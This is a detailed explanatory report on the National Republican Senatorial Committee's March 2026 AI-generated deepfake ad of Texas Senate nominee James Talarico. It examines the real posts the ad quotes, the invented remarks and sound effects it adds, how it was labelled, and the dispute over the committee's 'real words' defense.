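# The NRSC's March 2026 deepfake ad of James Talarico: how it was made, what it says, and how it was labeled and distributed

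## The ad, the committee that made it and the race it entered

On March 11, 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) released an 85-second online ad against James Talarico, then the Democratic nominee for US Senate in Texas. The NRSC is the national party committee that works to elect Republicans to the Senate. For more than a minute, the ad shows what appears to be Talarico reading his old social media posts aloud to the camera and enjoying them. He wrote the posts, but he did not make the video. AI software generated the face, the voice and a few pleased remarks between the posts. There is no evidence that Talarico ever made those remarks.

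A deepfake is realistic video or audio, made with AI, of a real person doing or saying something that was never recorded. The term applies even when the words are the person's own and only the footage is fabricated. Most of the Talarico ad fits that description and a small part goes further, so the committee could defend the ad as quotation while critics called it fabrication.

A narrator opens the ad by announcing "a dramatic reading of James Talarico's most memorable tweets." The synthetic Talarico (the AI-generated figure) then reads five passages, wearing a blazer and an open-collared shirt. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) opens by describing him beaming in front of a Texas flag. In CNN's *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, Daniel Dale dates the posts on race, religion and transgender issues to 2021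 and the last one, about a Planned Parenthood event that Talarico attended as a teenager, to 2013. A second off-screen voice (the echo voice) repeats a word or two from the posts; Reuters heard it whisper "white men." The text of the posts also appears on screen, and The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops* points out that it sometimes covers the synthetic Talarico's mouth. A small label in the bottom right corner reads "AI GENERATED." The narrator returns at the end to declare the reading over.

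The NRSC published a transcript of the ad in a press release the same day. The committee wrote in the release that it had used AI software "to visualize Talarico reading his own words," but it did not name the software.

### The candidate and the race

Talarico was 36, a state representative from the Austin area. He had taught sixth-grade English in San Antonio before he won his seat in the Texas House in 2018, and he was studying at a Presbyterian seminary. He built a national following as a progressive Christian who quotes Scripture, which Radcliffe (2026), in *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*, described as central to his victory in November. Cooper (2026), in *Texas has its own Zohran Mamdani with viral video star Senate candidate*, reported for the Associated Press that few people outside his district had known him, and traced much of his following to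 long podcast interviews and heavy online posting. The interviews and posts also gave his critics, in Cooper's words, "hours and hours of material to mine."

Talarico won the Democratic primary on March 3 with about 52 percent of the vote, beating US Representative Jasmine Crockett. No Republican won a majority, so John Cornyn, the four-term incumbent, and Ken Paxton, the state attorney general, went to a runoff on May 26. The NRSC was backing Cornyn, and Republican leaders in Washington were pleading with President Donald Trump to do the same, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). When the ad came out, then, the committee had no nominee to promote in Texas, and its preferred candidate was still running against another Republican. An attack on Talarico would help whichever of them won. The state also looked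 favorable to Republicans, having last elected a Democrat to the Senate in 1988 and backed Trump by nearly 14 points in 2024.

Conservatives started uploading old clips of Talarico as soon as the primary ended. Cooper's March 6 report describes several. In one, a speech on the floor of the Texas House, Talarico says that God is nonbinary; he later said he meant, a little provocatively, that God is beyond gender. In another, he says the southern border should have a giant welcome mat out front, and the clip stops before he adds "and a lock on the door." Chris LaCivita, a Republican consultant, shared the 2021 post in which Talarico called radicalized white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, and suggested it was "great ad copy." LaCivita was working for a super PAC (an outside group that may raise and spend without limit) that supported Cornyn.

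Within days the NRSC used the post in its ad, where it is the first one the synthetic Talarico reads. This doesn't necessarily mean LaCivita was involved in the ad, since the post was already circulating, but it does show how closely the committee followed material that other Republicans had just picked out. The press release offers a smaller example. In it, committee spokesperson Samantha Cantrell accused Talarico of "advocating for open borders," though none of the posts in the published transcript is about the border. The accusation fits the welcome-mat clip, which is not in the ad.

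Talarico's campaign seems to have first treated the ad like the other attacks it had faced that week. Its spokesperson, JT Ennis, had already complained to the Associated Press about opponents who "lob stale attacks to mislead Texans." The campaign gave the same sentence to the Washington Examiner, which had the first look at the ad. In a later reply to Dale at CNN, Ennis referred to "deepfake AI videos" instead of "stale attacks."

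Campaigns in this race had already used AI-generated video. Paxton's campaign had run an ad in which a fake Cornyn dances happily with Crockett, with small text at the end calling the AI material satire. Cornyn's campaign had shown a fake Wesley Hunt, a third Republican candidate who lost in the primary, holding a Pomeranian, to portray him as a "show dog." That ad carried no AI disclosure, Dale reports. Crockett's campaign would not answer directly when Texas reporters asked whether AI had generated a picture of her with a huge crowd. But the dancing and the dog were sight gags. Reuters puts the dancing ad among videos that are "more obviously fake," and its joke depends on viewers knowing that Cornyn and Crockett never really danced. The Talarico ad also contains a joke, but its central image is a politician talking to a camera, which politicians do every day.

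### The Schumer ad

When Katie Glueck of the New York Times saw the Talarico ad, she first wondered whether a committee could make such an ad. Her colleague Tiffany Hsu answered, in the paper's *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, that it could and had already done so in October 2025.

By then the NRSC had been experimenting for some weeks. In September it published an AI music video, according to the news outlet NOTUS. Politico's Adam Wren, quoted in Common Dreams' *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026), also listed an ad simulating a group chat among Democrats. On October 14 the NRSC released "No Thanks, Janet," which attacked Governor Janet Mills of Maine as she entered that state's Senate race. Townhall's *'No Thanks, Janet!' NRSC Comes Out Swinging Against Janet Mills Bid* (2025) covered the ad that day. In it, a narrator lists grievances such as higher prices and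 poor schools, and several speakers reply with a sarcastic "Thanks, Janet."

The NRSC said AI had generated part of the Mills ad but did not say which part. Its transcript attributes two short lines, "I'll never raise taxes" and "Welcome home," to "Mills." Three days later, the committee released a deepfake of Chuck Schumer speaking and labeled the speaker "AI-Chuck Schumer." Given the different labels, Mills's lines most likely came from real recordings, and AI generated other parts of the ad.

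On October 17, the seventeenth day of a federal government shutdown, the NRSC posted a 30-second ad featuring a fake Chuck Schumer, the New York senator who led the Senate Democrats. Under harsh light in what look like the halls of the Senate, the fake Schumer twice says, "Every day gets better for us." The real Schumer had said this to Punchbowl News, a political news site, which quoted him in an October 9 article. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) established that the article included no audio or video of the quotation. The committee therefore had no clip of the damaging remark to play.

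In Punchbowl's article, Schumer went on to give his reason, saying that Democrats had known health care would be the focal point and had prepared for it, while Republicans had expected them to give in within a day or two. The ad leaves this out. According to the NRSC transcript, the narrator instead claims that Schumer thinks "playing with American's livelihoods is just a game," and asks, "Really Chuck, how's that?" The ad then shows real footage of service members in line at a food bank, and of White House officials and a Republican senator describing the harm the shutdown was doing. It ends with a close-up of the fake Schumer grinning widely, which the Associated Press (2025) called "some artistic license," though the committee claimed only to be visualizing a quotation.

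Set beside each other, the two ads look like this:

| | Schumer ad | Talarico ad |
|---|---|---|
| Released | October 17, 2025 | March 11, 2026 |
| Length | 30 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Real quotations | One line from a text interview the week before | Five passages from posts of 2021 and 2013 |
| Words the fake figure speaks, by the NRSC's transcripts | 12 (one line, twice) | About 170 |
| Invented speech | None | Several admiring remarks between the posts |
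| Stated defense | "Chuck Schumer's own words" | "Talarico's real words" |

Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, defended the Schumer ad by saying that the words were his and that video let voters "see and hear" them. She told the Associated Press that AI content would have to stay within "legal and ethical parameters." In March a source familiar with the committee's thinking gave Dale nearly the same defense of the Talarico ad, saying that the committee had only visualized Talarico's real words and also mentioning the parameters. The defense is accurate about what the fake Schumer says, because the real Schumer said every word and the ad invented his face, tone and location. But the fake Talarico also makes remarks that appear in none of his posts, such as "Oh I love this one too!" Dale asked the source about these added remarks, and the source had no comment.

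Some critics had rejected the defense even in October, when it was at its strongest. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the committee could have laid the quotation over a picture of Schumer, as campaigns often do, and that a deepfake is not the same thing. His objection applies even when the quotation is real. A captioned picture gives the viewer Schumer's words, while a deepfake also adds a way of saying them. Rodriguez more or less conceded that this was the attraction when she told NPR that the video showed voters "how proud he is of his shutdown." Software generated that proud delivery, and the printed quotation does not show whether Schumer felt proud when he spoke to Punchbowl.

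The Talarico ad gives viewers more indication than the earlier Schumer ad that its clip is staged. The Schumer narrator introduces the fake clip with "When asked about the government shutdown, Schumer said," so a viewer could easily take it for footage of him answering the question. The Talarico narrator calls the clip a dramatic reading, which at least hints at a performance, although it leaves open who is performing, and a candidate could read his own posts for a video. But the age of Talarico's posts makes his clip more misleading in another way. They were about five years old or older, whereas Schumer was commenting on a shutdown that was still going on. A smiling man who reads the old posts now and says "So true" appears to be endorsing them again as a nominee.

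### Why CNN singled out the Talarico ad

The committee had a clear reason to use the method again. Its earlier AI ads had drawn only a few thousand views, NOTUS reported, while the Schumer ad had almost 500,000 on X by the afternoon it came out. The post also included a direct link to donate to the committee, according to The Daily Beast. Rodriguez replied to the criticism on X: "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose."

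In December 2025 the committee released another ad about Mills, "The Janet Mills Collection," which presents her policies as a line of clothes and accessories. Harikrishnan (2025), in *AI-Driven Attack Ad Puts Maine Governor Janet Mills at Center*, describes heavy use of AI-generated video of Mills. She doesn't speak in the ad, though, and in the NRSC transcript a female narrator has every line.

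Dale was comparing the Talarico ad with this series when he wrote that it was the committee's first to feature a fake candidate "talking in a lifelike manner for so long." His claim covers only the NRSC's ads and rests on duration, since the fake Schumer had talked too. At least one other Republican group went further than the NRSC in what it made up. Reuters describes a video from the Senate campaign of Georgia congressman Mike Collins in which a fake Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator Collins hoped to unseat, says he has only ever seen a farm on Instagram.

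Still, length matters a good deal in this kind of fake. The fake Schumer spoke only one sentence, and real footage and a narrator filled much of that ad. The fake Talarico has to carry the NRSC's ad alone, looking into the camera for more than a minute while his mouth, voice and expression match about 170 words. Dale saw the ad as an example of how far the technology had come in a short time and of where attack ads might be heading.

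## The real posts: wording, dates and context

The NRSC defended the ad as Talarico's own words, and the five passages are genuine. Common Dreams, which condemned the ad, confirmed that the posts were real. The Texas Tribune (2026) reviewed many of Talarico's old statements the week the ad came out, and its quotations from these posts match the published transcript word for word. There is no sign that the committee altered any wording. But it chose which sentences to keep and how to order them, and those choices matter a good deal for the posts on terrorism and on God.

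The table lists the passages in the order in which the synthetic Talarico reads them.

| Passage | Date | What it was about | Talarico's later comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country" | March 2021 | Mass shootings of Black, Latino and Asian Americans | Racism is wrong, but he would word such statements differently |
| His office is the first in the Capitol to put pronouns on its business cards | 2021, exact day unknown | Making transgender Texans feel welcome | Trans people "deserve dignity and equality" |
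| "I told them in my faith, God is non-binary" | 2021, probably October | A bill on transgender students in school sports | "God is beyond gender" |
| "There but for the grace of God go I" | March 2021, in the same thread as "Radicalized white men" | How young white men become radicalized | None known on this passage |
| "the only teenage boy" at a march in 2004 | January 2013 | A video that reminded him of the march | None known |

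### "Radicalized white men"

Talarico wrote this post during his second term in the Texas House. On March 16, 2021, a gunman killed eight people at three spas in Atlanta, and Fox News reported that Talarico was responding to that attack. He began with the victims of three shootings: "Black Americans in a church," "Mexican Americans in a store," and then the Asian Americans in the spas. He most likely meant the 2015 church shooting in Charleston, South Carolina, and the 2019 store shooting in El Paso, though he didn't name either one. The sentence about radicalized white men followed as his conclusion from the three attacks. The synthetic Talarico skips the opening and starts with the conclusion, and the published transcript doesn't mention any shooting.

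Talarico's next post linked to a CNN article about a Department of Homeland Security report from Trump's first term. According to the Tribune, the department had found that white supremacist extremists were the deadliest domestic terror threat in the country. That finding supports most of what Talarico wrote, but it doesn't match his wording. He singled out a race and a sex rather than an ideology. The two groups overlap heavily, but only his includes a white man radicalized by hatred of the government. Talarico's "greatest" is also broader than "deadliest," since it could refer to the number of plots or to the damage a group might do in future.

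Talarico's post is a reasonable inference from the department's finding. If nearly all the white supremacists who carry out attacks are white men, then radicalized white men as a whole must be at least as deadly as white supremacists. But a critic could fairly point out that Talarico drew this inference himself and the department did not.

Karlis, writing in the San Antonio Current, called the post correct and cited a different Homeland Security report, from May 2021. Talarico can't have relied on that report, because it appeared about two months after he posted. It is also weaker support, because by Karlis's summary the department placed white supremacist terrorism among the greatest threats to national security, while Talarico had written "the greatest."

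The NRSC had known about the post for months before LaCivita called it great ad copy. In September 2025, shortly after Talarico entered the race, Fox News ran a story about the post, and Joanna Rodriguez of the NRSC said in a statement that he was one of many Democrats who "vilify Republicans at any cost." Ennis, Talarico's spokesperson, told Fox that Talarico had spent years criticizing "billionaire-run algorithms" that radicalize young men. That fairly described another part of the thread, though Ennis left out the word "white."

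### Pronouns on business cards

The next post in the ad, which Dale dates to 2021, is about Talarico's own staff. He wrote that the Capitol "can be a hostile environment for our trans neighbors" and announced that his office was the first in the building's history "to add pronouns to our official business cards." He called this "a small way to tell trans Texans" that they were welcome.

This passage seems to lose the least context in the ad. The synthetic Talarico reads both the announcement and the reason for it, and the committee isn't known to have cut the passage from a longer thread. In its press release, the committee described Talarico as "bragging" about the cards, which is unfriendly but has some basis, since he did claim to be first.

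A viewer in 2026 might miss the year. Texas legislators spent much of 2021 on bills to keep transgender students off school teams that matched their gender identity. Talarico argued against one of them in committee in April and voted against another in October. Such bills are probably what he meant by a hostile environment.

The post was also circulating before the ad. The Washington Free Beacon's *'Every White American' Spreads the 'Virus' of Racism* listed it, under the heading "Pronoun trailblazer," as one of six examples of old Talarico posts that went viral right after the primary. The list also included "God is non-binary."

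### "God is non-binary"

The third post needs the most context. Talarico wrote that "over and over Christians used scripture to justify bullying trans kids," and that he answered, "in my faith, God is non-binary." The echo voice adds "#txlege," a hashtag for the Texas legislature, which is the only indication in the transcript that the post was about a bill.

The bill was House Bill 25, which required public school students to compete in interscholastic sports according to the biological sex recorded on a birth certificate from around the time of birth. The Texas House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2021) shows that the House passed it 76 to 54 on the night of October 14, with Talarico voting no. The bill took effect on January 18, 2022, according to LegiScan's *TX HB25* (2021).

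The debate that day was long and often personal. Representative Swanson, the bill's lead author, argued that it would protect girls' safety and their chance to win, and that it mostly wrote into law an existing rule of the University Interscholastic League, which runs school sports in Texas. Representative M. González answered that nobody had filed a complaint with the League about a transgender athlete. She said the months of debate were themselves hurting children, and cited 10,800 crisis contacts from young Texans to the Trevor Project, a support organization for LGBTQ youth. Swanson replied that schools had been calling the League for guidance, including about three particular students.

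Talarico gave his speech during this debate. In the part quoted in The Daily Signal's *Texas Senate Candidate Raises Eyebrows With Answer to What He Loves*, he said the worst part of listening to 15 hours of committee testimony was how many Christians "used scripture to justify hurting children." The post matches this passage so closely that he probably wrote it that day or soon after, although he may have made the same point in committee earlier in the year.

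*NOTE TO TALARICO* (O'Neil, 2026), by a conservative critic, quotes the rest of Talarico's argument. Talarico said that the opening lines of Genesis use a masculine Hebrew noun for God's divinity and a feminine one for God's spirit, and concluded that "God is both masculine and feminine, and everything in between." Because Genesis also has God making human beings in God's own image, he argued, transgender children bear that image too, and "there's nothing wrong with them." His post kept the bullying and the line about God but left out the step that connected them, so the ad leaves it out too.

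Talarico's opponents also argued from the Bible. Before the vote, Representative Schaefer told the Texas House that Genesis was a good source but that members had to understand it correctly. He read out the verse in which God creates human beings "male and female," and another in which Jesus repeats it. The House voted to print Schaefer's remarks in its journal but did not print Talarico's speech.

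O'Neil objects partly on linguistic grounds. The Hebrew word for spirit, *ruach*, is grammatically feminine, and biblical Hebrew has no masculine alternative, so readers can't tell from its gender whether the Holy Spirit is female. O'Neil adds that the Bible never uses feminine pronouns for the Spirit and consistently uses masculine ones for God the Father and for Jesus. This seems to be a good argument against inferring a gender identity from the noun. But O'Neil also writes that God is outside creation and not bound by human understandings of sex, which is close to what Talarico now says he meant.

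Talarico gave that later account in remarks collected in Grabien's *James Talarico Defends His Remarks, ‘God Is Non-Binary’*. He granted the comment was "a little provocative" but said it wasn't theologically controversial, because most Christians "would acknowledge that God is beyond gender." He cited Paul's statement in Galatians that there is neither male nor female in Christ, and suggested that anyone who objected should take it up with Paul. He gave the Tribune much the same answer in February 2026, before the ad.

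"Beyond gender" is a milder claim than the one Talarico made in 2021, when he described God as masculine, feminine and everything in between. That description includes every gender in God rather than placing God outside gender, and many Christians who believe God is beyond gender would reject it. He also used the word "non-binary", which some people use for their own identity. "Beyond gender" is a plausible account of what he believes, but it doesn't quite restate the speech.

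It didn't settle the matter with conservative Christians either. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that conservative evangelicals were dismayed at Talarico's use of scripture to defend positions they find morally reprehensible. They objected to this line and to his argument about abortion based on the Annunciation, when the angel Gabriel told Mary she would bear Jesus. Talarico had said on Joe Rogan's podcast that God asked for Mary's consent first.

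Unlike Schumer's quotation, this one came from a speech recorded on video. The clip of Talarico's House speech was already spreading online, so the committee didn't need a deepfake to show him expressing the idea.

#### What he now says about the bill

Talarico said on Fox News in September that he opposed transgender athletes playing in girls' sports if it put safety or fairness at risk. The Texas Tribune (2026) described this as a reversal. In 2021 he had said "some things are more important than perfectly fair competition in sports." He told Fox that he had voted against the Republican bills because they were "overly broad," and that he had supported amendments to narrow them.

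The House's record of October 14 supports his account of the amendments. He voted for three that would have left the decision to local school boards, limited the bill to sports with individual scoring, and limited it to schools with a licensed counselor. He also offered his own, which would have accepted other government records and apparently dropped the requirement that the entry on a birth certificate be made around the time of birth. The House rejected all four.

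But Talarico also voted for the first amendment of the day, which would have killed the bill by striking its enacting clause. So at least when the debate opened, he preferred no bill to a narrower one. Paxton called the new position part of a "long saga of lies and flip-flops," and the head of Equality Texas, an LGBTQ rights group, said the organization expected better of him.

### "There but for the grace of God go I"

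After the post about God, the synthetic Talarico returns to the thread about the shootings without indicating the change. Talarico applied the saying "There but for the grace of God go I" to the gunmen. People use it to admit that someone else's misfortune or wrongdoing could have been their own. "As a white man, I'm susceptible to the same radicalization," he wrote. He said he was thankful for an early exposure to diversity and for explicit lessons in equality, inclusion and justice, and added that not all white boys are so lucky.

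Here the committee made its main cut:

| In Talarico's 2021 thread | In the ad |
|---|---|
| Victims in a church, a store and the spas | Absent |
| Radicalized white men as the greatest domestic terrorist threat | Read first |
| Link to the article on the Homeland Security finding | Absent |
| "There but for the grace of God go I," and his own upbringing | Read fourth, after the posts about pronouns and God |
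| Online platforms that "stoke hate for profit" | Absent |
| A proposal to teach diversity, equity and inclusion in schools | Absent |

The words "the same radicalization" refer to the radicalized white men in the earlier post. In the ad, two unrelated posts and about a third of the reading come in between, and the line just before the saying is about God and transgender children, so a listener could have trouble working out what "the same" refers to. The separation also makes one argument sound like two remarks about white people. Talarico accused a group in the thread and then said he could have ended up in it, but in the ad the admission comes later and sounds like a new comment on white boys.

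The committee did, however, keep the admission in which Talarico includes himself. It could have cut that passage if it had wanted only the harshest version of him.

The missing parts would have made Talarico's reasoning clearer, but they also included a policy his opponents could attack. Talarico argued that algorithms lead young people from funny memes to white nationalist propaganda, and that public schools had to respond. He said he was leading legislation to "explicitly teach" diversity, equity and inclusion, and to make school districts above a certain size hire an officer for it. Governor Greg Abbott attacked this part in March, telling Talarico that most Texas voters opposed "your crazy DEI mandates."

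### The 2004 march

The last post, from January 2013, is much older than the others. Talarico was 23 and teaching in San Antonio, more than five years before he first won office. He wrote that a video had reminded him of attending Planned Parenthood's 2004 March for Women's Lives as "the only teenage boy" there. The ad keeps the phrase "this video", but nothing in the transcript indicates what the video was.

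The march was in Washington on April 25, 2004, when Talarico was 14. The Guttmacher Institute, which researches reproductive health, puts the crowd at hundreds of thousands of men, women and children. Talarico was almost certainly not the only teenage boy there, and he was presumably joking about how out of place he had felt. Center for American Progress' *March for Women's Lives* describes a group of Planned Parenthood peer educators aged 15 to 18 who had come from Wisconsin, but it doesn't mention whether any were boys.

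Planned Parenthood was one of seven organizations that sponsored the march, according to the National Communication Association's *Choice and the 2004 March for Women's Lives* (2009), which summarizes research by Sara Hayden of the University of Montana. The others included the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Organization for Women, and groups representing Black women and Latinas. The organizers first called it the March for Freedom of Choice, but women of color persuaded them to change the name and widen the message. Abortion rights were central, but the marchers also called for birth control, sex education and public support for mothers and children.

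Talarico himself called it Planned Parenthood's march, so the ad repeats his error about the sponsor. The error happens to suit the committee, because many conservative voters know Planned Parenthood mainly as an abortion provider. In the original post, Talarico, then 23, recalled going to the march at 14 and feeling conspicuous there. The ad puts the sentence at the end of a list of the nominee's "most memorable tweets," where it reads as a statement about abortion, a subject that none of the other four passages touches on.

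### How the press release differs from the ad

The NRSC's press release announcing the ad described Talarico's posts less carefully than the ad did. It said they included "calling white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat to our country." Talarico had written "radicalized white men," and the synthetic Talarico in the ad says "radicalized" when reading the post aloud.

Dropping "radicalized" changes who the sentence is about, just as a claim about drunk drivers is not a claim about all drivers. The Homeland Security finding offers real support for the original post and almost none for the committee's version. The committee's "real words" defense applies to the ad's reading of this post, but not to the release, where the committee replaced his words with its own. The ad does come closer to the release's version at one point, when the echo voice repeats "White men" without "radicalized."

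The release also shortened the line about God. Talarico had written that God is non-binary "in my faith," which presents the idea as his belief. The committee described him as "claiming" it and left out "in my faith." This is a smaller change, and Talarico himself left out those words in the passage of the speech that O'Neil quotes.

Cantrell also accused Talarico of advocating "open borders," but none of the five passages is about that. She was describing his "extreme statements" in general, so she may not have meant the posts in the ad. Common Dreams, however, applied her description to the posts that the synthetic Talarico reads.

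"Open borders" was a common Republican line about Talarico that month, used by both Abbott and a spokesperson for the Republican National Committee. The phrase doesn't fit his stated position well. Besides the lock that the clipped video left out, he supported changes to the asylum system, better screening at ports of entry, and a path to legal status for some immigrants already in the country.

### Whether the posts were fair game

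Rodriguez taunted Democrats, telling Dale they were "panicking after hearing James Talarico's own words." But there is also a serious case for quoting the posts. Talarico wrote them in public, under his own name, and he was an elected legislator when he wrote four of the five. Two of those four concerned his official work, one describing his office's business cards and the other his opposition to a bill. Voters choosing a senator have an obvious interest in what a candidate has said about race, religion and gender, and candidates don't get to decide which of their statements opponents may quote. The Tribune compared the "nonbinary" line to Beto O'Rourke's vow to take away AR-15 rifles, which hurt him when he ran for governor in 2022.

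The posts were even more relevant because Talarico was campaigning on civility and a politics of love. The 2025 Fox News story contrasted that message with other things he had written in 2021. He called Senator Ted Cruz a traitor on the day of the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, and in November he asked whether Abbott was a governor or "a White supremacist troll." A voter might reasonably want to know whether Talarico had since had a change of heart or was softening his tone for a different audience.

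This argument is strong for the four posts from 2021 but weak for the one from 2013, when he held no office and was recalling something he did at 14. It justifies quoting the posts, which Republicans had been doing since the primary without a deepfake. That doesn't settle whether it justifies showing him reading them with pleasure.

Democrats tended to respond by attacking Republicans' motives. Matt Angle, a Democratic strategist in Texas, called the attacks "entirely predictable" and said Republicans needed a constant culture war to keep voters' minds off insurance premiums and low wages. That may be true, but it doesn't answer people who are troubled by the posts.

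In an interview with the New York Times after the primary, Talarico said he still held the principles behind the statements, "that racism is immoral and wrong, that trans people deserve dignity and equality," and that they came from his faith. "But I probably would have said them differently," he added. He responded similarly when an interviewer confronted him with a May 2020 post in which he compared racism to a virus and wrote that white Americans "spread it wherever we go." In remarks quoted by Fox News, he said he might now choose another metaphor, but "the values that I hold are still the same."

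Over the following months he conceded more. He told CBS that he "certainly" regretted some statements, but accused Paxton of clipping his "cringey comments" to distract from corruption. Soave (2026), in *James Talarico Regrets Going Full Woke*, thought it was probably inevitable that some politicians would regret what they had posted from roughly 2014 to 2024, when progressive signaling felt necessary. In the September interview on Fox News, Talarico retracted his 2021 statement to a House committee that modern science recognizes six sexes, which he had made while asking how a sports bill would treat intersex children. He now said that there were two, along with a small number of people with genetic abnormalities, and that he had "missed the mark" on some past statements.

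The line about six sexes isn't in the ad, and Talarico doesn't appear to have withdrawn any of the five passages that are, so the committee could say with some justification that he still stood by the views in them. But he had also said, within about a week of the ad's release, that he would probably put such things differently today, and the synthetic Talarico reads the passages without that reservation.

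## What the ad added: invented remarks, echoes and a meme sound

Between the posts, the synthetic Talarico talks about them. The published transcript contains six of these invented remarks.

| Invented remark | Where it comes | Words | Attitude it gives him |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh I remember this one." | Before the post on radicalized white men | 5 | Fondness, as for an old favorite |
| "So true, so true." | After the same post | 4 | Complete agreement, in the present |
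| "Oh I love this one too!" | Before the post on pronouns | 6 | Delight, with "too" implying that he loved the last one |
| "Oh this one is touching." | Before the post on God | 5 | Being moved by his own writing |
| "Should have been a preacher." | After the "grace of God" passage | 5 | Vanity about his own eloquence |
| "Oh and best for last!" | Before the post on the 2004 march | 5 | Relish, and a ranking of the march above everything else |

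The invented remarks total 30 words and the five passages from the posts total 143, so about one in six of the synthetic Talarico's 173 words is invented. Dale heard "so touching" where the transcript has "touching," but the extra word would barely change the share. At an even pace, the invented remarks would take up ten or fifteen seconds of the ad.

Most of the invented remarks make no claim about race, religion or gender. They are comments on the posts that make Talarico seem to be reminiscing. "So true, so true" is different because it has him agree with the posts outright. The real Talarico still stood by the principles but not quite by the wording, so the remark is about half right as an account of his views.

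Of the invented remarks, "Oh and best for last!" probably changes the meaning of its post the most, because it introduces a memory of feeling out of place at 14 as the thing Talarico is proudest of. "Should have been a preacher" is more of a private joke, in which Talarico, a seminary student, admires his own sermon.

The ad's narrator could have linked the five posts, so the invented remarks weren't needed as transitions, though a few could pass for a host's patter. Two of the remarks come after a post, so they don't introduce anything. The "grace of God" passage has no introduction, which makes it easy to hear as a continuation of the post about God.

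The ad's real posts and invented remarks are easy to confuse. The NRSC transcript puts both in quotation marks under Talarico's name, below a statement that the software shows him "reading his own words." The Washington Examiner quoted three of the posts and none of the remarks. Reuters quoted "So true. So true," but described the figure as reciting old social media posts, so a reader could suppose that Talarico had posted those words too. Tuquero (2026), in a fact-checking article for PolitiFact, correctly wrote that the posts were real and the clips of him reading them were not, but did not mention the remarks. If even reporters explaining the fake did not clearly separate the posts from the remarks, an ordinary viewer had little chance of telling them apart.

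### The narrator, the flag and the posts on screen

The narrator's promise of "a dramatic reading" borrows a comedy format in which a performer delivers trivial or embarrassing text, such as an angry product review, as if it were Shakespeare. The reader is usually not the author, and the humor comes from the mismatch between the reader and the words.

In this ad, Talarico himself appears to read his tweets aloud and enjoy them. Viewers who know the figure is synthetic can take this as parody, but for those who don't, the joke is that Talarico is vain enough to stage a dramatic reading of his own tweets. The narrator's phrase "most memorable tweets" fits both interpretations, as sarcasm in the first and as Talarico's own description in the second.

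The clip's backdrop is a Texas flag, which is very ordinary for a Texas politician and not funny. It makes the clip look like something from Talarico's own campaign.

The committee also put the text of the posts on screen, partly over the figure's mouth. The text serves an honest purpose by showing viewers that the quotations have a source. It could in principle also help them tell the quotations from the invented remarks, which have no post to display, but I expect few people to watch an attack ad that closely.

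More likely, the real posts make the fake footage seem credible, because someone who recognizes one of them, or looks it up and finds it, has a reason to trust the rest of the clip.

### The echo voice and the scream

Max Flugrath, a Democratic strategist at the voting-rights group Fair Fight Action, gave the fullest description of the soundtrack in The Bulwark the following week. His account differs slightly from the transcript and from what journalists heard.

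| Sound | Published transcript | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| "White men" | Present, spoken by "Voice Over 2" | A whisper, according to Reuters; a deep, hollow reverb, according to The Bulwark |
| "Pronouns" | Absent | Echoed, according to The Bulwark |
| "#txlege" | Present | Not mentioned |
| "White boy" | Present | Not mentioned |
| Scream after the march post | Absent | Present, according to The Bulwark |

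The whisper and the reverb may well be the same sound, since an editor can add reverb to a whisper. The missing "pronouns" is harder to explain, because the transcript includes three other echoes. Either Flugrath misremembered or the transcriber missed one. A transcription error is quite possible, since the same document misspells Talarico's name as "Talarcio."

The scream has no words, so a transcript could reasonably leave it out. Dale and Reuters don't mention it either, so Flugrath is the only source for it, and he was writing to help Democrats answer the ad. But there is little reason to doubt him, because he identifies the exact sound and its place in a video that anyone could watch.

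The echo voice mostly repeats words for groups of people. It repeats "white men" and "white boy" but not "terrorist," "justice" or "lucky," so a listener who remembers only the echoes will remember Talarico as someone preoccupied with white men. The voice also says "#txlege," a hashtag that the synthetic Talarico skips when he reads the tweet. Nobody would normally say a hashtag aloud, so this seems to be a joke about reading tweets.

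Flugrath identifies the scream as the "FAHH" sound. Know Your Meme, a site that catalogs internet jokes, traces it to Taileons, a YouTuber and Twitch streamer who says he recorded it in 2024. It seems to be an exaggerated shout of "fuck." The sound became popular on TikTok in late August 2025. One user remixed it into a rap song, and another added it to football footage in a video that drew more than 3.4 million views in ten days. A video of someone imitating the shout got 7.6 million views in a week. In the comments, people posted pictures of cartoon characters saying "Fahh," often while dying.

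Flugrath says that people use the sound for painful hits and "epic fails," as in these examples. The trend was about six months old by March 2026. In the ad, the sound completes a joke that the invented remarks set up. The synthetic Talarico promises the best for last and reads the post about the march, and then the scream marks it as a humiliation. Flugrath thinks the committee hoped to turn "conviction into cringe." The scream could also stand for the pain of having to listen to him, but in both readings the joke's target is the memory of a 14-year-old.

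### The "real words" defense

The source who spoke to Dale defended the ad by saying that "all we have done is visualize" what Talarico really wrote. This defense fails for the invented remarks, which he did not write. If the committee had printed the five passages in a leaflet, in quotation marks, nobody could have complained about the wording. But if the leaflet had added "'So true, so true,' says Talarico," it would have contained a made-up quotation, even without any use of AI. The source had no comment on the invented remarks.

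In the committee's favor, the remarks are short, and they invent no vote, policy or fact about Talarico's life. The fake Ossoff's line about farms is a more damaging confession. But the attack on Talarico was largely about his attitude. The press release accused him of "bragging" about the pronouns on his business cards, and in the ad the fake Talarico introduces that post with "Oh I love this one too!" The committee manufactured footage that seems to confirm its own accusation. Without the remarks, the ad would have been only a few seconds shorter, and the claim about real words would have applied to everything the figure says.

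The defense is much stronger for the quotations, since all 143 words appear to be Talarico's. The Advocate found that a later ad from Paxton's campaign took fragments of Talarico's remarks about Christianity, God and gender, altered some of the wording and scripted them into a speech he never gave. The NRSC cut and reordered his sentences but handled them carefully by comparison.

Whether "visualizing" a real quotation changes it remains in dispute. Farid, who had made a similar objection to the Schumer ad, told Dale that even if the tweets are real, "seeing the candidate read them lands differently" and that people can reasonably call the result deceptive. In October, Gizmodo's *A GOP Account Posted a Chuck Schumer Deepfake* described the traditional way of attacking someone with a quotation, which is to have a narrator read it in a scary voice while the text appears in red.

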